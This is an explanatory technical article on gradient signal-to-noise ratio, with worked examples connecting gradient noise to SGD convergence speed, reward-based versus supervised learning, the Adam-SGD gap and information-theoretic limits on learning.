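# Gradient signal-to-noise ratio, convergence speed and what makes a problem hard to learn

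## What are signal and noise in a gradient?

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how reliable a single training step of a neural network is. Each step makes a small correction to the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and the training procedure estimates that correction from a small random sample of data. The signal is the average of this estimate over all possible samples, and the noise is the amount by which any one estimate differs from that average. When the noise is much larger than the signal, most of the movement in each step is random, and training needs smaller steps, larger samples or more time. The ratio therefore affects how fast a network can learn a task. It also helps explain why some tasks that take one line to state are nearly impossible to learn this way, and why learning from rewards tends to be slower than learning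 from worked examples.

### From the loss to a noisy step

A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on one example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The average loss over all the data, $L(\theta)$, depends only on the parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it.

The gradient of $L$ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope shows, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, whether a change in that parameter raises or lowers the loss, and by how much. Gradient descent takes a short step against the gradient and then repeats:

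$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, G, \qquad G = \nabla L(\theta).$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. $G$ is the true gradient, averaged over all the data.

Computing $G$ exactly for a large model would take a full pass through the data for every step. With millions or billions of examples, practitioners use a random estimate instead, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a few examples, averages their gradients and uses the average to take a step. The sample is called a batch, and the number of examples in it is the batch size $B$. Strictly, SGD means a batch of one, and "mini-batch" gradient descent covers anything between one example and the whole dataset, but people commonly use "SGD" for any batch size.

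Textbook batches hold 32, 64 or 128 examples. Language models use far more. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), each step of that model's pre-training used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 17 million tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.0004. The whole run covered 7.1 trillion tokens, so even this enormous batch was about one part in 420,000 of the data. (The optimizer was AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the learning rate is not comparable with one for plain SGD.)

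### The ratio, with numbers

The usual notation comes from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018). The gradients of individual examples $x$ scatter around the true gradient $G$, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each entry of $\Sigma$ measures how the slopes for a pair of parameters vary together across examples, and the diagonal holds the variance of each slope. The sum of the diagonal, the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance, which equals the average squared distance between one example's gradient and $G$.

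Averaging over a batch leaves the signal where it was and shrinks the noise, because errors from independent draws partly cancel. The expected squared error of a batch gradient is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, and so

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|G|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B} = \frac{B\,|G|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

Take four examples and a network with two parameters.

| Example | Gradient | Difference from the mean | Squared length of the difference |
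|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3) | (4, 2) | 20 |
| 2 | (−2, −1) | (−4, −2) | 20 |
| 3 | (4, −3) | (2, −4) | 20 |
| 4 | (0, 5) | (−2, 4) | 20 |

The mean gradient is $G = (2, 1)$, with squared length 5. The total variance is 20, so a batch of one has a low SNR of 5/20 = 0.25. If the batch is example 2, the estimate points exactly opposite to the true gradient, so the parameters move the wrong way.

Quadrupling the batch cuts the variance from 20 to 5 and raises the SNR to 1. The SNR is a ratio of squares, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) only halves, from about 4.5 to about 2.2, which is the length of the true gradient. In a network with very many parameters, and noise spread evenly over them, almost all of the error is perpendicular to $G$. An SNR of 1 then means a step about 45 degrees off course, and an SNR of 0.01 means about 84 degrees. Even a step 84 degrees off makes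 a little progress, which is why training with tiny batches works.

Dividing by $B$ assumes that examples are drawn independently, so the same one can appear twice in a batch. Sampling without replacement gives a smaller variance, and McCandlish and colleagues replace the factor $1/B$ with $1/B - 1/D$ for a dataset of size $D$. A batch of four from a dataset of four would therefore have no noise. The correction is negligible for datasets of realistic size.

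The squared length of a sampled gradient overestimates the signal on average, because it includes noise. The same four gradients have squared lengths of 45, 5, 25 and 25, which average 25, but the squared length of the true gradient is only 5. The difference of 20 is exactly the variance. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that in general, the expected squared length of a batch gradient is $|G|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, so the overestimate is largest when the noise is large and the samples are few. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) corrects for this by averaging $N$ sampled gradients, squaring the length of the average and subtracting the estimated variance divided by $N$. If the result is negative, the paper sets the signal to zero.

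### One dataset, many ratios

The SNR depends on the current parameter values as much as on the data. Welling (2014), in *Exploiting the Statistics of Learning and Inference*, gives the simplest case, a model whose only parameter is its guess at the mean of a bell curve. When the guess is far off, nearly every data point pulls it in the same direction, so a handful of points is enough to show which way to move it. When the guess is close to the right answer, about half the points pull it left and half pull it right.

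With a squared-error loss, the true gradient is the distance between the guess and the mean, and the per-example variance is the variance of the data. The SNR is therefore $B$ times the squared distance divided by that variance. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, a guess that is off by 10 has an SNR of 100 from a single example. When the guess is off by 0.1, a single example from the same data gives an SNR of 0.01, and a batch of 100 is needed to raise the SNR to 1.

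Welling saw the same decline in a small spam classifier with ten input features. His measure, the "learning signal-to-noise ratio", started large and fell rapidly towards zero, although every step used all 3,681 examples. The noise in this measure is how much the gradient would vary between datasets of the same size. Welling proposes stopping training, or finding more data, once the ratio is probably below 1.

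### Gradients from rewards

Everything so far has been about supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model acts without a right answer to copy, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, the state $s_t$ is the problem plus the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the reward $R$ might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt is called an episode, $\tau$. The model's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action in each state.

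The quantity to increase is the expected reward $J(\theta)$, an average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. A finished episode has a fixed reward. What the parameters change is how probable each episode is, so the gradient of $J$ involves the gradient of a probability $p_\theta(\tau)$, and there are far too many episodes to sum over. The way round this is the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the sum back into an average over episodes that the model actually samples. The probabilities with which the environment responds drop out, since they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains, in the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, is

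$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

A single sampled episode gives one value of the expression in brackets. This value is the REINFORCE estimate, the original policy gradient, from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The definition of the SNR stays the same, with the true gradient now the average over all episodes, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the single-episode estimates, and $B$ the number of episodes. Most practical versions first subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the baseline as a way to reduce variance.

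Supervised training on a reference answer uses almost the same expression. It also sums $\nabla \log \pi$ over the tokens of a text and raises their probability. But the text comes from the dataset instead of the model, and every token has the same fixed weight instead of one that depends on a reward.

Suppose we train a model on one problem with one correct answer, which it currently produces in 1 attempt out of 100. Supervised training gets the same gradient every time, so there is no noise. Under REINFORCE, 99 episodes out of 100 have zero reward and contribute a gradient of zero, while the other contributes the full supervised gradient. The average REINFORCE gradient points in the same direction as the supervised gradient but is 1/100 as long, and the SNR of a single episode is 1/99.

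Real training is less extreme, since problems have many acceptable solutions and supervised examples differ from one another, but the gap is still measurable. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics using both supervised and reward-based training. The reward-based runs used GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE that samples several answers to each problem and scores each one against the rest of its group. They computed the SNR defined above for each layer's weight matrix, and under GRPO it stayed far below the supervised value throughout training.

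### Other ratios under the same name

Some papers use "SNR" for a different quantity, and others report the inverse. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) divides the variance by the squared length of the true gradient, so a larger value is worse. The gradient noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$, is the inverse of the SNR at batch size one. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* reports the square root of the SNR.

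In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Roberts and Tedrake split each update into a part parallel to the true gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Their ratio is the average squared length of the parallel part divided by that of the perpendicular part. They acknowledge that this definition counts a step in exactly the wrong direction as signal, so even a random walk unrelated to the task has a ratio above zero.

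The four gradients from the earlier table give quite different figures under these conventions.

| Ratio | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared true gradient over variance (the SNR here) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Inverse, variance over squared true gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Square root of the SNR | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power along the true gradient over power across it | 1.5 | 3 |

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language-model agents, also includes the effect of regularization on the gradient in its noise term. Regularization here means the extra terms in the objective that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its outputs varied. Their effect is largely systematic, so a larger batch would average away sampling error but leave most of this noise in place.

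### Noise and informativeness

"Gradient variance" also has a second meaning in the literature, and in that sense more of it is better. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, hold the network's parameters $w$ fixed and ask how far the true gradient moves when one target function $h$ takes the place of another from the same class $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, w) = \mathbb{E}_h \big| \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \big|^2.$$

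$F_h$ is the loss when $h$ provides the labels, averaged over all inputs, so it has no sampling error. The randomness comes from the choice of target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret this variance as the amount of "signal" about the target in the gradient, and warn in a footnote against confusing it with the variance of SGD's estimates. We can call the variance over the data *noise* and the variance over possible targets *informativeness*.

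Suppose that the right function is one of two, equally likely, and that the true gradient is (2, 1) under the first and (2, −1) under the second. Their average is (2, 0), and each differs from it by one unit, so the informativeness is 1. The squared length of either gradient is 5, of which 4 comes from the part common to both. A step along the common part may well lower the loss, for instance by shrinking outputs that are all too large, but it doesn't help distinguish the two functions. With a total variance of 20, as before, a batch of 4 gives an SNR of 1, but a batch of 20 is needed to reduce the noise to the size of the informativeness.

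A high SNR does not guarantee that a network is learning its intended target. If the true gradient were (2, 1) under both targets, increasing the batch size could make the SNR arbitrarily high, but the informativeness would still be zero.

For squared-error loss, the gradient separates exactly into a part that depends on the target and a part that every target shares. The gradient on an example is the prediction minus the label, times the gradient $g$ of the prediction, and only the product of the label and $g$ involves the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compute their empirical SNR from that product alone, dividing the squared length of its average by its variance over the data. This is again a ratio over data, so an experimenter can measure it for a single target, but it leaves out the shared part of the gradient.

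Parities are the standard case in which the two kinds of variance behave differently. A parity function indicates whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the learner does not know which bits count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a bound on the informativeness that halves with each extra input bit if the network's sensitivity to its parameters stays fixed. The sampling noise need not shrink as bits are added.

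## How does the signal-to-noise ratio set the speed of gradient descent?

Noise slows gradient descent because it requires shorter steps. If the loss had a constant slope, noise would not slow progress in the long run, because the errors of different steps would cancel. But where the loss curves upwards, a random sideways movement raises it on average. The learning rate has to be small enough for progress along the true gradient to outweigh this increase.

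### The progress of one step

The optimization literature uses $L$ for a limit on curvature, so the loss is $f(\theta)$ from here on. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. A move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ then satisfies

$$f(\theta') \le f(\theta) + G\cdot(\theta'-\theta) + \tfrac{L}{2}|\theta'-\theta|^2.$$

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, apply this inequality to a step of SGD and take the average. The batch gradient equals $G$ on average, so the middle term becomes $-\eta|G|^2$. The last term depends on the mean squared length of the batch gradient, which is $|G|^2$ plus the variance. If $r$ is the SNR of the batch gradient, that sum is $|G|^2(1+1/r)$, and

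$$\mathbb{E}f(\theta') \le f(\theta) - \eta|G|^2 + \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}|G|^2\Big(1+\frac1r\Big).$$

The gain grows with $\eta$ and the damage with $\eta^2$. The best compromise, and the guaranteed progress that it gives, are

$$\eta = \frac1L\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{progress} = \frac{|G|^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

Without noise, the progress would be $|G|^2/2L$. Noise multiplies it by $r/(1+r)$, which is close to $r$ when $r$ is small and close to 1 when $r$ is large.

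The four gradients in the earlier table had a true gradient of squared length 5. With $L=1$, a noise-free step at the best learning rate of 1 lowers the loss by 2.5. A batch of one has an SNR of 0.25, so the best learning rate is 0.2 and the progress is 0.5. A batch of four has an SNR of 1 and the progress is 1.25, or 2.5 times as much for four times the data. If a batch of one is used with a learning rate of 1, the gain is 5 and the damage is 12.5, so the loss can rise by 7.5 in an average step.

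These figures are exact for a bowl with the same curvature in every direction. For other losses they are pessimistic, because the bound treats all the noise as if it lay along the most sharply curved direction, and noise along flat directions does much less harm.

### From one step to a whole run

To turn progress per step into a number of steps, we need to know how large the gradient is when the loss is still far from its minimum $f^*$. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition supplies this. It requires, for some $\mu>0$ and at every point,

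$$\tfrac12|G|^2 \ge \mu\,(f(\theta)-f^*).$$

The slope can only vanish where the loss is at its minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show that least-squares problems satisfy it, and so do some non-convex functions, such as $x^2+3\sin^2x$. Substituting it into the one-step bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta')-f^*] \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}\Big)(f(\theta)-f^*).$$

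If $r$ stays constant, the remaining error shrinks by the same factor at every step. The number of steps needed is then roughly $(L/\mu)(1+1/r)$ times the logarithm of the total factor by which the error must shrink, so it is roughly proportional to $1/r$ when $r$ is small.

Suppose that $L/\mu=10$, that a batch of one has an SNR of 0.01, and that the goal is to cut the error a hundredfold.

| Batch size | SNR | Steps | Examples used |
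|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | about 4,650 | about 4,650 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 505 | 5,050 |
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 49 | 49,000 |
| No noise | infinite | 44 | – |

Increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 cuts the number of steps ninefold and barely increases the amount of data used. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 saves only 41 steps and requires 40,000 more examples. The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches save too few steps to justify the extra data.

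Momentum can reduce the number of steps, but it doesn't weaken their dependence on the noise. *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt, 2018) analyses Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, on strongly convex losses (bowls that curve upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction). With acceleration, the number of steps grows with the square root of $L/\mu$ rather than with $L/\mu$ itself, which would bring the 4,650 steps down to roughly 1,500, but it still grows linearly with $1/r$.

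SGD can stall even when the gradient's variance is low. Geffner and Domke (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, fitted one bell curve in up to 128 dimensions to another, using a family of mismatch measures with a parameter α. At α = 0, SGD converged in about 30 steps whatever the dimension. At the other values they tried, it made hardly any progress in 1,000 steps in 128 dimensions, even after they averaged 10,000 samples per gradient and tuned the step size over 14 orders of magnitude. Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, did not help. Some of these failures came with very small gradient variance, because the true gradient was smaller still. They measure SNR as the squared mean divided by the mean square, which is the factor $r/(1+r)$ above. At the starting point with α = 0.4, it was about $1.2\times10^{-10}$ for each component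 of the gradient, against 1/3 at α = 0. Matching that 1/3 would take an average over about four billion samples.

### When the ratio has a floor

The calculation so far kept $r$ constant, which is a strong assumption. The true gradient shrinks to zero as descent approaches a minimum, so $r$ does too unless the noise shrinks at least as fast.

The strong growth condition expresses this requirement. It holds with constant $\rho$ if the mean squared length of the stochastic gradient is never more than $\rho|G|^2$. In terms of the SNR $r$, this means $1+1/r\le\rho$, so $r$ never drops below $1/(\rho-1)$. Under this condition and PL, Vaswani and colleagues prove that SGD with a constant learning rate of $1/(\rho L)$ multiplies the error by at most $1-\mu/(\rho L)$ per step. This is the formula above with the smallest $r$ the condition allows.

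Strong growth can hold only if every example's gradient is zero wherever the true gradient is zero. A model that fits all its training data perfectly meets this condition at its solution, because each example's loss is at its minimum.

In a small artificial problem with 101 parameters and 101 examples, each example's loss is the squared error of a different parameter. The SNR of a single example is exactly 0.01 at every point. The noise arises because each example is informative about only 1/101 of the model, even though all the labels are correct. With the best learning rate, a step on one example sets that example's parameter to its correct value, so the expected error falls by 1/101 of its current value per step. Reducing the expected error a hundredfold takes 463 steps. The full gradient solves the problem in one step, but that step uses all 101 examples.

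In other problems, the worst-case SNR gives a loose upper limit on the number of steps. For convex losses that fit all their data, Vaswani and colleagues prove that a weaker condition holds, in which the mean squared gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining loss instead of to $|G|^2$. Under this condition, $r$ can fall to about $\mu/L$ even if all examples have the same curvature limit $L$. With $L/\mu=10$, the SNR formula then gives about 460 steps for a hundredfold improvement. For strongly convex losses, their direct proof shows that 44 steps are enough to cut the squared distance to the solution a hundredfold.

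### When the noise stays

If a model can't fit all its data, the examples still disagree at the minimum. The noise settles at some variance $\sigma^2$, and $r=|G|^2/\sigma^2$ falls to zero with the gradient. Even the best step then makes progress of only about $|G|^4/(2L\sigma^2)$. Writing $e$ for the remaining error and using PL again, this is at least $2\mu^2e^2/(L\sigma^2)$. Halving the error cuts the progress per step to a quarter, and after $k$ steps the error is about

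$$e_k \approx \frac{L\sigma^2}{2\mu^2k}.$$

With noisy gradients, the number of steps needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, whereas without noise it grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Karimi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for SGD with decaying step sizes, using an upper limit on the mean squared gradient in place of $\sigma^2$.

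For the model that only estimates the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the formula gives a typical distance of 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. A plain average of the same number of data points has the same typical error. Bottou and colleagues point out that a faster rate would violate the Cramér–Rao bound, a statistical limit on the precision of such estimates. So in this case the slowness comes from the data, and a better optimizer could not remove it.

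SGD with a fixed learning rate does not converge to the minimum. The one-step bound guarantees progress only while $r/(1+r)$ is above $\eta L/2$. With $\eta L=0.01$, the SNR must be above about 0.005. Bottou and colleagues show that the error falls geometrically at first and then levels off at a value proportional to $\eta$.

One remedy is to shrink the learning rate. Each halving of the rate halves the error floor but doubles the number of steps needed to reach it, so the error is again proportional to $1/k$. The rate can also shrink too fast. Bottou and colleagues cite a one-parameter problem in which overestimating the curvature constant caused this, and the parameter was still more than 0.01 from the solution after a billion steps.

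Practitioners can also increase the batch size $B$ during training. If $B$ grows in proportion to $1/|G|^2$, the SNR stays constant and the error falls geometrically with each step. However, the last few batches are very large, and the total number of examples still grows as $1/\varepsilon$. This method saves time if enough processors can share each batch.

Bottou and colleagues estimate that full-batch gradient descent, which uses all $n$ examples at every step, takes time proportional to $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. SGD takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of the size of the dataset. When $n$ is in the billions and $\varepsilon$ is not too small, SGD is much faster despite its noisier gradients.

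In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured which regime real networks fall into. They trained small and large versions of a convolutional image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures, for 1.6 million steps at fixed learning rates. The small network could not fit all the pictures. Its loss and SNR levelled off, and the SNR settled higher at higher learning rates, as the stalling condition predicts.

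The large network's SNR kept falling, although it should have stayed above a floor because the network could fit the data. The typical length of the stochastic gradients shrank as the 0.78th power of the length of the true gradient, whereas strong growth requires a power of 1. In terms of the squared ratio, a hundredfold fall in the true gradient reduced the SNR by a factor of about 8. With fixed noise, the factor would have been 10,000. If PL held as well, the number of steps would grow roughly as $\varepsilon^{-0.22}$, so each tenfold cut in the error would multiply the number of steps by about 1.7. This is much closer to the geometric regime than to the $1/\varepsilon$ one. On smaller subsets of the pictures the exponent approached 1, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that the network was not large enough for the full dataset. They also note that many large foundation models are trained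 on datasets too big for them to memorize.

### What no algorithm can avoid

PL rules out stationary points that are not global minima, but typical deep networks have such points, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge. Without PL, the usual goal is only to reach a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε, which need not be a good solution.

The one-step bound still limits how many steps can have a gradient longer than ε. Each such step lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}$, and the loss can fall by at most $\Delta$, the initial loss minus its minimum, so there can be at most about $\frac{2L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}(1+\frac1r)$ of them. Vaswani and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem under strong growth. With a fixed noise of $\sigma^2$, the SNR at the target gradient length ε is $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, and the limit becomes proportional to $L\Delta\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$.

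*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that in the worst case, no method that has only noisy gradients of bounded variance can beat this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a problem built as a chain, where an exact gradient reveals one new relevant coordinate at a time and a method has to find about $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Noise then hides the next coordinate. Its slope is usually reported as zero and appears only with a probability of about $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, scaled up to keep the average correct, so a method has to wait for a nonzero report at each step of the chain. The noise has the same form as in the earlier REINFORCE example, where 99 episodes out of 100 contributed nothing.

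Noise therefore multiplies the number of gradients that the noise-free problem needs. Arjevani and colleagues explain that for convex losses, noise only adds to that number. Suppose that $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and the SNR at the target is 0.01. If we ignore constants, the non-convex problem needs about a million gradients. The convex one needs about 100 for the descent (the square root of 10,000) plus 100 for the noise.

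In the non-convex case, methods can need fewer gradients if they reuse the same example at two nearby points. If each example's gradient changes smoothly, most of its error is common to both points and cancels in the difference. This lowers the exponent from 4 to 3, which here reduces a million gradients to about 100,000 if the smoothness constants are equal. Arjevani and colleagues prove that 3 is the best possible exponent under the same smoothness assumption. These are all worst-case results, and real networks may be much easier to optimize than the chain.

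### Slow without noise

The condition number $L/\mu$ measures how unevenly the loss curves, and it multiplies the number of steps just as $1+1/r$ does. Whatever the batch size, the steepest direction limits the learning rate, which makes progress along the flattest direction tiny.

In a 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to find where the slope of a curve made of straight pieces changes, and by how much. The input is the curve's height at $n=100$ evenly spaced points. The exact answer is a linear function of these heights, computed by taking each height, subtracting twice the next one and adding the one after that. A single linear layer can represent this function, the loss is convex, and the labels contain no errors. Training was still very slow, and the output remained visibly wrong at the corners of the curve.

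Gradient descent is slow here because neighbouring heights are almost equal, so the inputs vary enormously along smooth patterns and hardly at all along the patterns that reveal a corner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the condition number grows at least as fast as $n^{3.5}$, which is ten million for $n=100$. Their lower bound on the number of steps also applies to full-batch descent, so descent would still be slow with an infinite SNR.

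Changing the problem's geometry speeds up gradient descent. A convolutional layer, which applies the same three weights at every position, reduces the growth in the number of steps to $n^3$. Rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions then brings the condition number to about 1, and the number of steps no longer depends on $n$. The rescaling relies on the convolution because it is easy to rescale three input directions but hard to rescale a hundred. A deeper and more expressive network still blurred the corners.

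Increasing the batch size can test whether gradient noise is the main limit on training speed. If training takes nearly as many steps on the full dataset as on small batches, with the learning rate tuned for each, noise is not the main limit.

### Noise and the Adam gap

Researchers have applied that test to the long-standing question of why Adam usually trains language models much faster than SGD. One popular explanation was that gradient errors on text are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few examples produce enormous errors, and Adam's rescaling might protect against them. If so, the difference in speed should disappear as the noise does.

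In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the batch size in stages up to the full dataset on two image tasks and three language tasks, tuning the step size at each stage. On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and SGD grew because, beyond a certain batch size, SGD made about the same progress per step while Adam kept improving. With full batches, they got most of Adam's advantage from sign descent with momentum, a much simpler method that uses only the sign of each slope and moves every parameter by the same amount. With small batches, it was the worst method they tried.

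The one-step bound helps explain the difference. The average SGD step is $\eta G$ whatever the batch size, so less noise speeds up SGD only by allowing a larger $\eta$. If curvature already limits $\eta$, there is nothing to gain. Sign descent takes steps of fixed length, and noise changes how often the signs are right. When the noise is much larger than the slope, the average movement in the right direction grows with the square root of the batch size. (For the same reason, the factor $r/(1+r)$ describes SGD and doesn't carry over directly to Adam.)

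More recent experiments with small batches support this. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. After careful tuning, SGD with momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 and fell behind as the batch grew. When they trained a model with a billion parameters for 850,000 steps on batches of 16 sequences, SGD finished ahead of Adam. More noise narrowed the gap between Adam and SGD, which is the opposite of what the heavy-tail explanation predicts.

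Part of the effect arises because a fixed token budget gives large batches fewer steps. When Srećković and colleagues gave SGD more steps at the same batch size, it improved a lot and could eventually catch up. But the gap still grew with batch size when they compared runs with equal numbers of steps.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to images, genomes and molecules, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both methods. In nearly all settings, the advantage moved from SGD to Adam as the batch grew, but the batch size at which this happened varied widely. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's on a 50-million-parameter language model but 13% lower on ResNet50, an older image network. Changing ResNet50's normalization, activation function and type of convolution gave Adam a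 12% advantage on the same images.

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model compares convergence bounds for an SGD-like method and a sign-based method that stands in for Adam. Which bound is better depends on the gradient noise and on the ratio of two smoothness constants, one for steps measured by their largest component and the other for steps measured by ordinary length. If this ratio exceeds the cube root of the number of parameters, the SGD-like method has the better bound at every batch size. If it is smaller, the sign-based method has the better bound either at every batch size or only once the noise is small enough. All three outcomes occurred in the experiments. For example, Adam did better at every batch size on human DNA, while SGD did better on ResNet50 even at a batch size of 65,536. But the researchers assign each experiment to a case by its result, so the agreement is only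 weak evidence for the model.

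## How much information about the target can a noisy gradient carry?

Most of the step counts in the previous section apply only to particular methods, such as SGD. Information theory can give a minimum number of steps for every method that learns from noisy gradients. In this approach, the target function is an unknown message and each gradient is a noisy observation of it. The minimum comes from comparing how much information the learner needs with how much one gradient can carry.

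### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average amount by which observing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. If $A$ is one of $M$ equally likely targets, the initial uncertainty is $\log M$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. A report carries $\log M$ nats if it always identifies the target and none if it is unrelated to the target. A report on a fair coin toss that is right 90% of the time carries 0.37 nats, or about half a bit.

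Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a probability of error. If everything the learner has seen carries $I$ nats about which of the $M$ targets is the right one, then for any method of guessing,

$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

For a million targets, $\log M$ is 13.8 nats. A learner with 5 nats of information about the target guesses wrong at least 59% of the time, and a learner needs at least 11.7 nats to be right 90% of the time.

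### One gradient as a message

Suppose the network's parameters are fixed and the learner sees $Y = G_h + Z$, where $G_h$ is the true gradient under target $h$ and $Z$ is Gaussian noise, independent of the target, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each parameter. The informativeness $V$ is the average squared distance between $G_h$ and its mean over the targets, $\bar G$.

The mutual information between $h$ and $Y$ is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. Each one compares the distribution of $Y$ under a particular target with its distribution when the target is unknown. Putting any other distribution in place of the second one can only increase the average, so we can use a Gaussian centred on $\bar G$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres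 divided by $2\sigma^2$. Averaging over the targets gives

$$I(h;Y) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_h|G_h-\bar G|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}.$$

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) proves a more general form of this inequality. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses another common bound, which averages the divergence over pairs of targets. For Gaussian noise it gives $V/\sigma^2$, twice as large. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides the noise variance by $B$, so the limit for the batch gradient is $B$ times higher, the same as for $B$ separate gradients.

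In the earlier example with two possible targets, the true gradient was (2, 1) under one and (2, −1) under the other, so $V=1$. If the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 10 per parameter (20 in total, as before), one gradient carries at most 0.05 nats of information about the target. Picking the right target 95% of the time requires 0.49 nats, so any method needs at least 10 gradients. The best method, which averages the second slope across gradients and checks the sign of the average, needs 28.

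With $M$ targets and an allowed error probability of $\delta$, Fano's inequality gives a minimum number of gradients:

$$T \ge \frac{2\sigma^2}{V}\big[(1-\delta)\log M - \log 2\big].$$

If $V/\sigma^2$ is 0.01, finding one target among a million with 90% reliability takes at least about 2,350 gradients. With a trillion targets, the minimum roughly doubles, to about 4,800. Halving $V$ also roughly doubles the minimum, so the informativeness usually matters far more than the number of candidates. Parities are the extreme case, because $V$ falls exponentially with the number of bits while $\log M$ grows linearly.

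A low SNR doesn't imply that a gradient carries little information. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each of $d$ parameters has a total variance of $d\sigma^2$, and $V$ can be as large as the average squared length of the true gradient. The limit on the information can therefore be as high as $d/2$ times the SNR. With a million parameters and an SNR of 0.0001, that is 50 nats, enough in principle to choose among $10^{21}$ targets. SGD cannot use this information because it only moves along the noisy gradient. A learner that could compare the noisy gradient with the gradient expected for each candidate target might learn much more from it.

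Real gradient noise also differs from $Z$ because it comes from the examples, so it can depend on the target. A learner that knows the input and the network's parameters may be able to work out an example's label from its gradient, even when the average gradient barely depends on the target. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) therefore warns that a true gradient nearly independent of the target does not by itself prove that SGD will fail. Such a learner still faces a cruder limit, because a message with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log k$ nats. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, as does a right-or-wrong reward for a whole episode of reinforcement learning.

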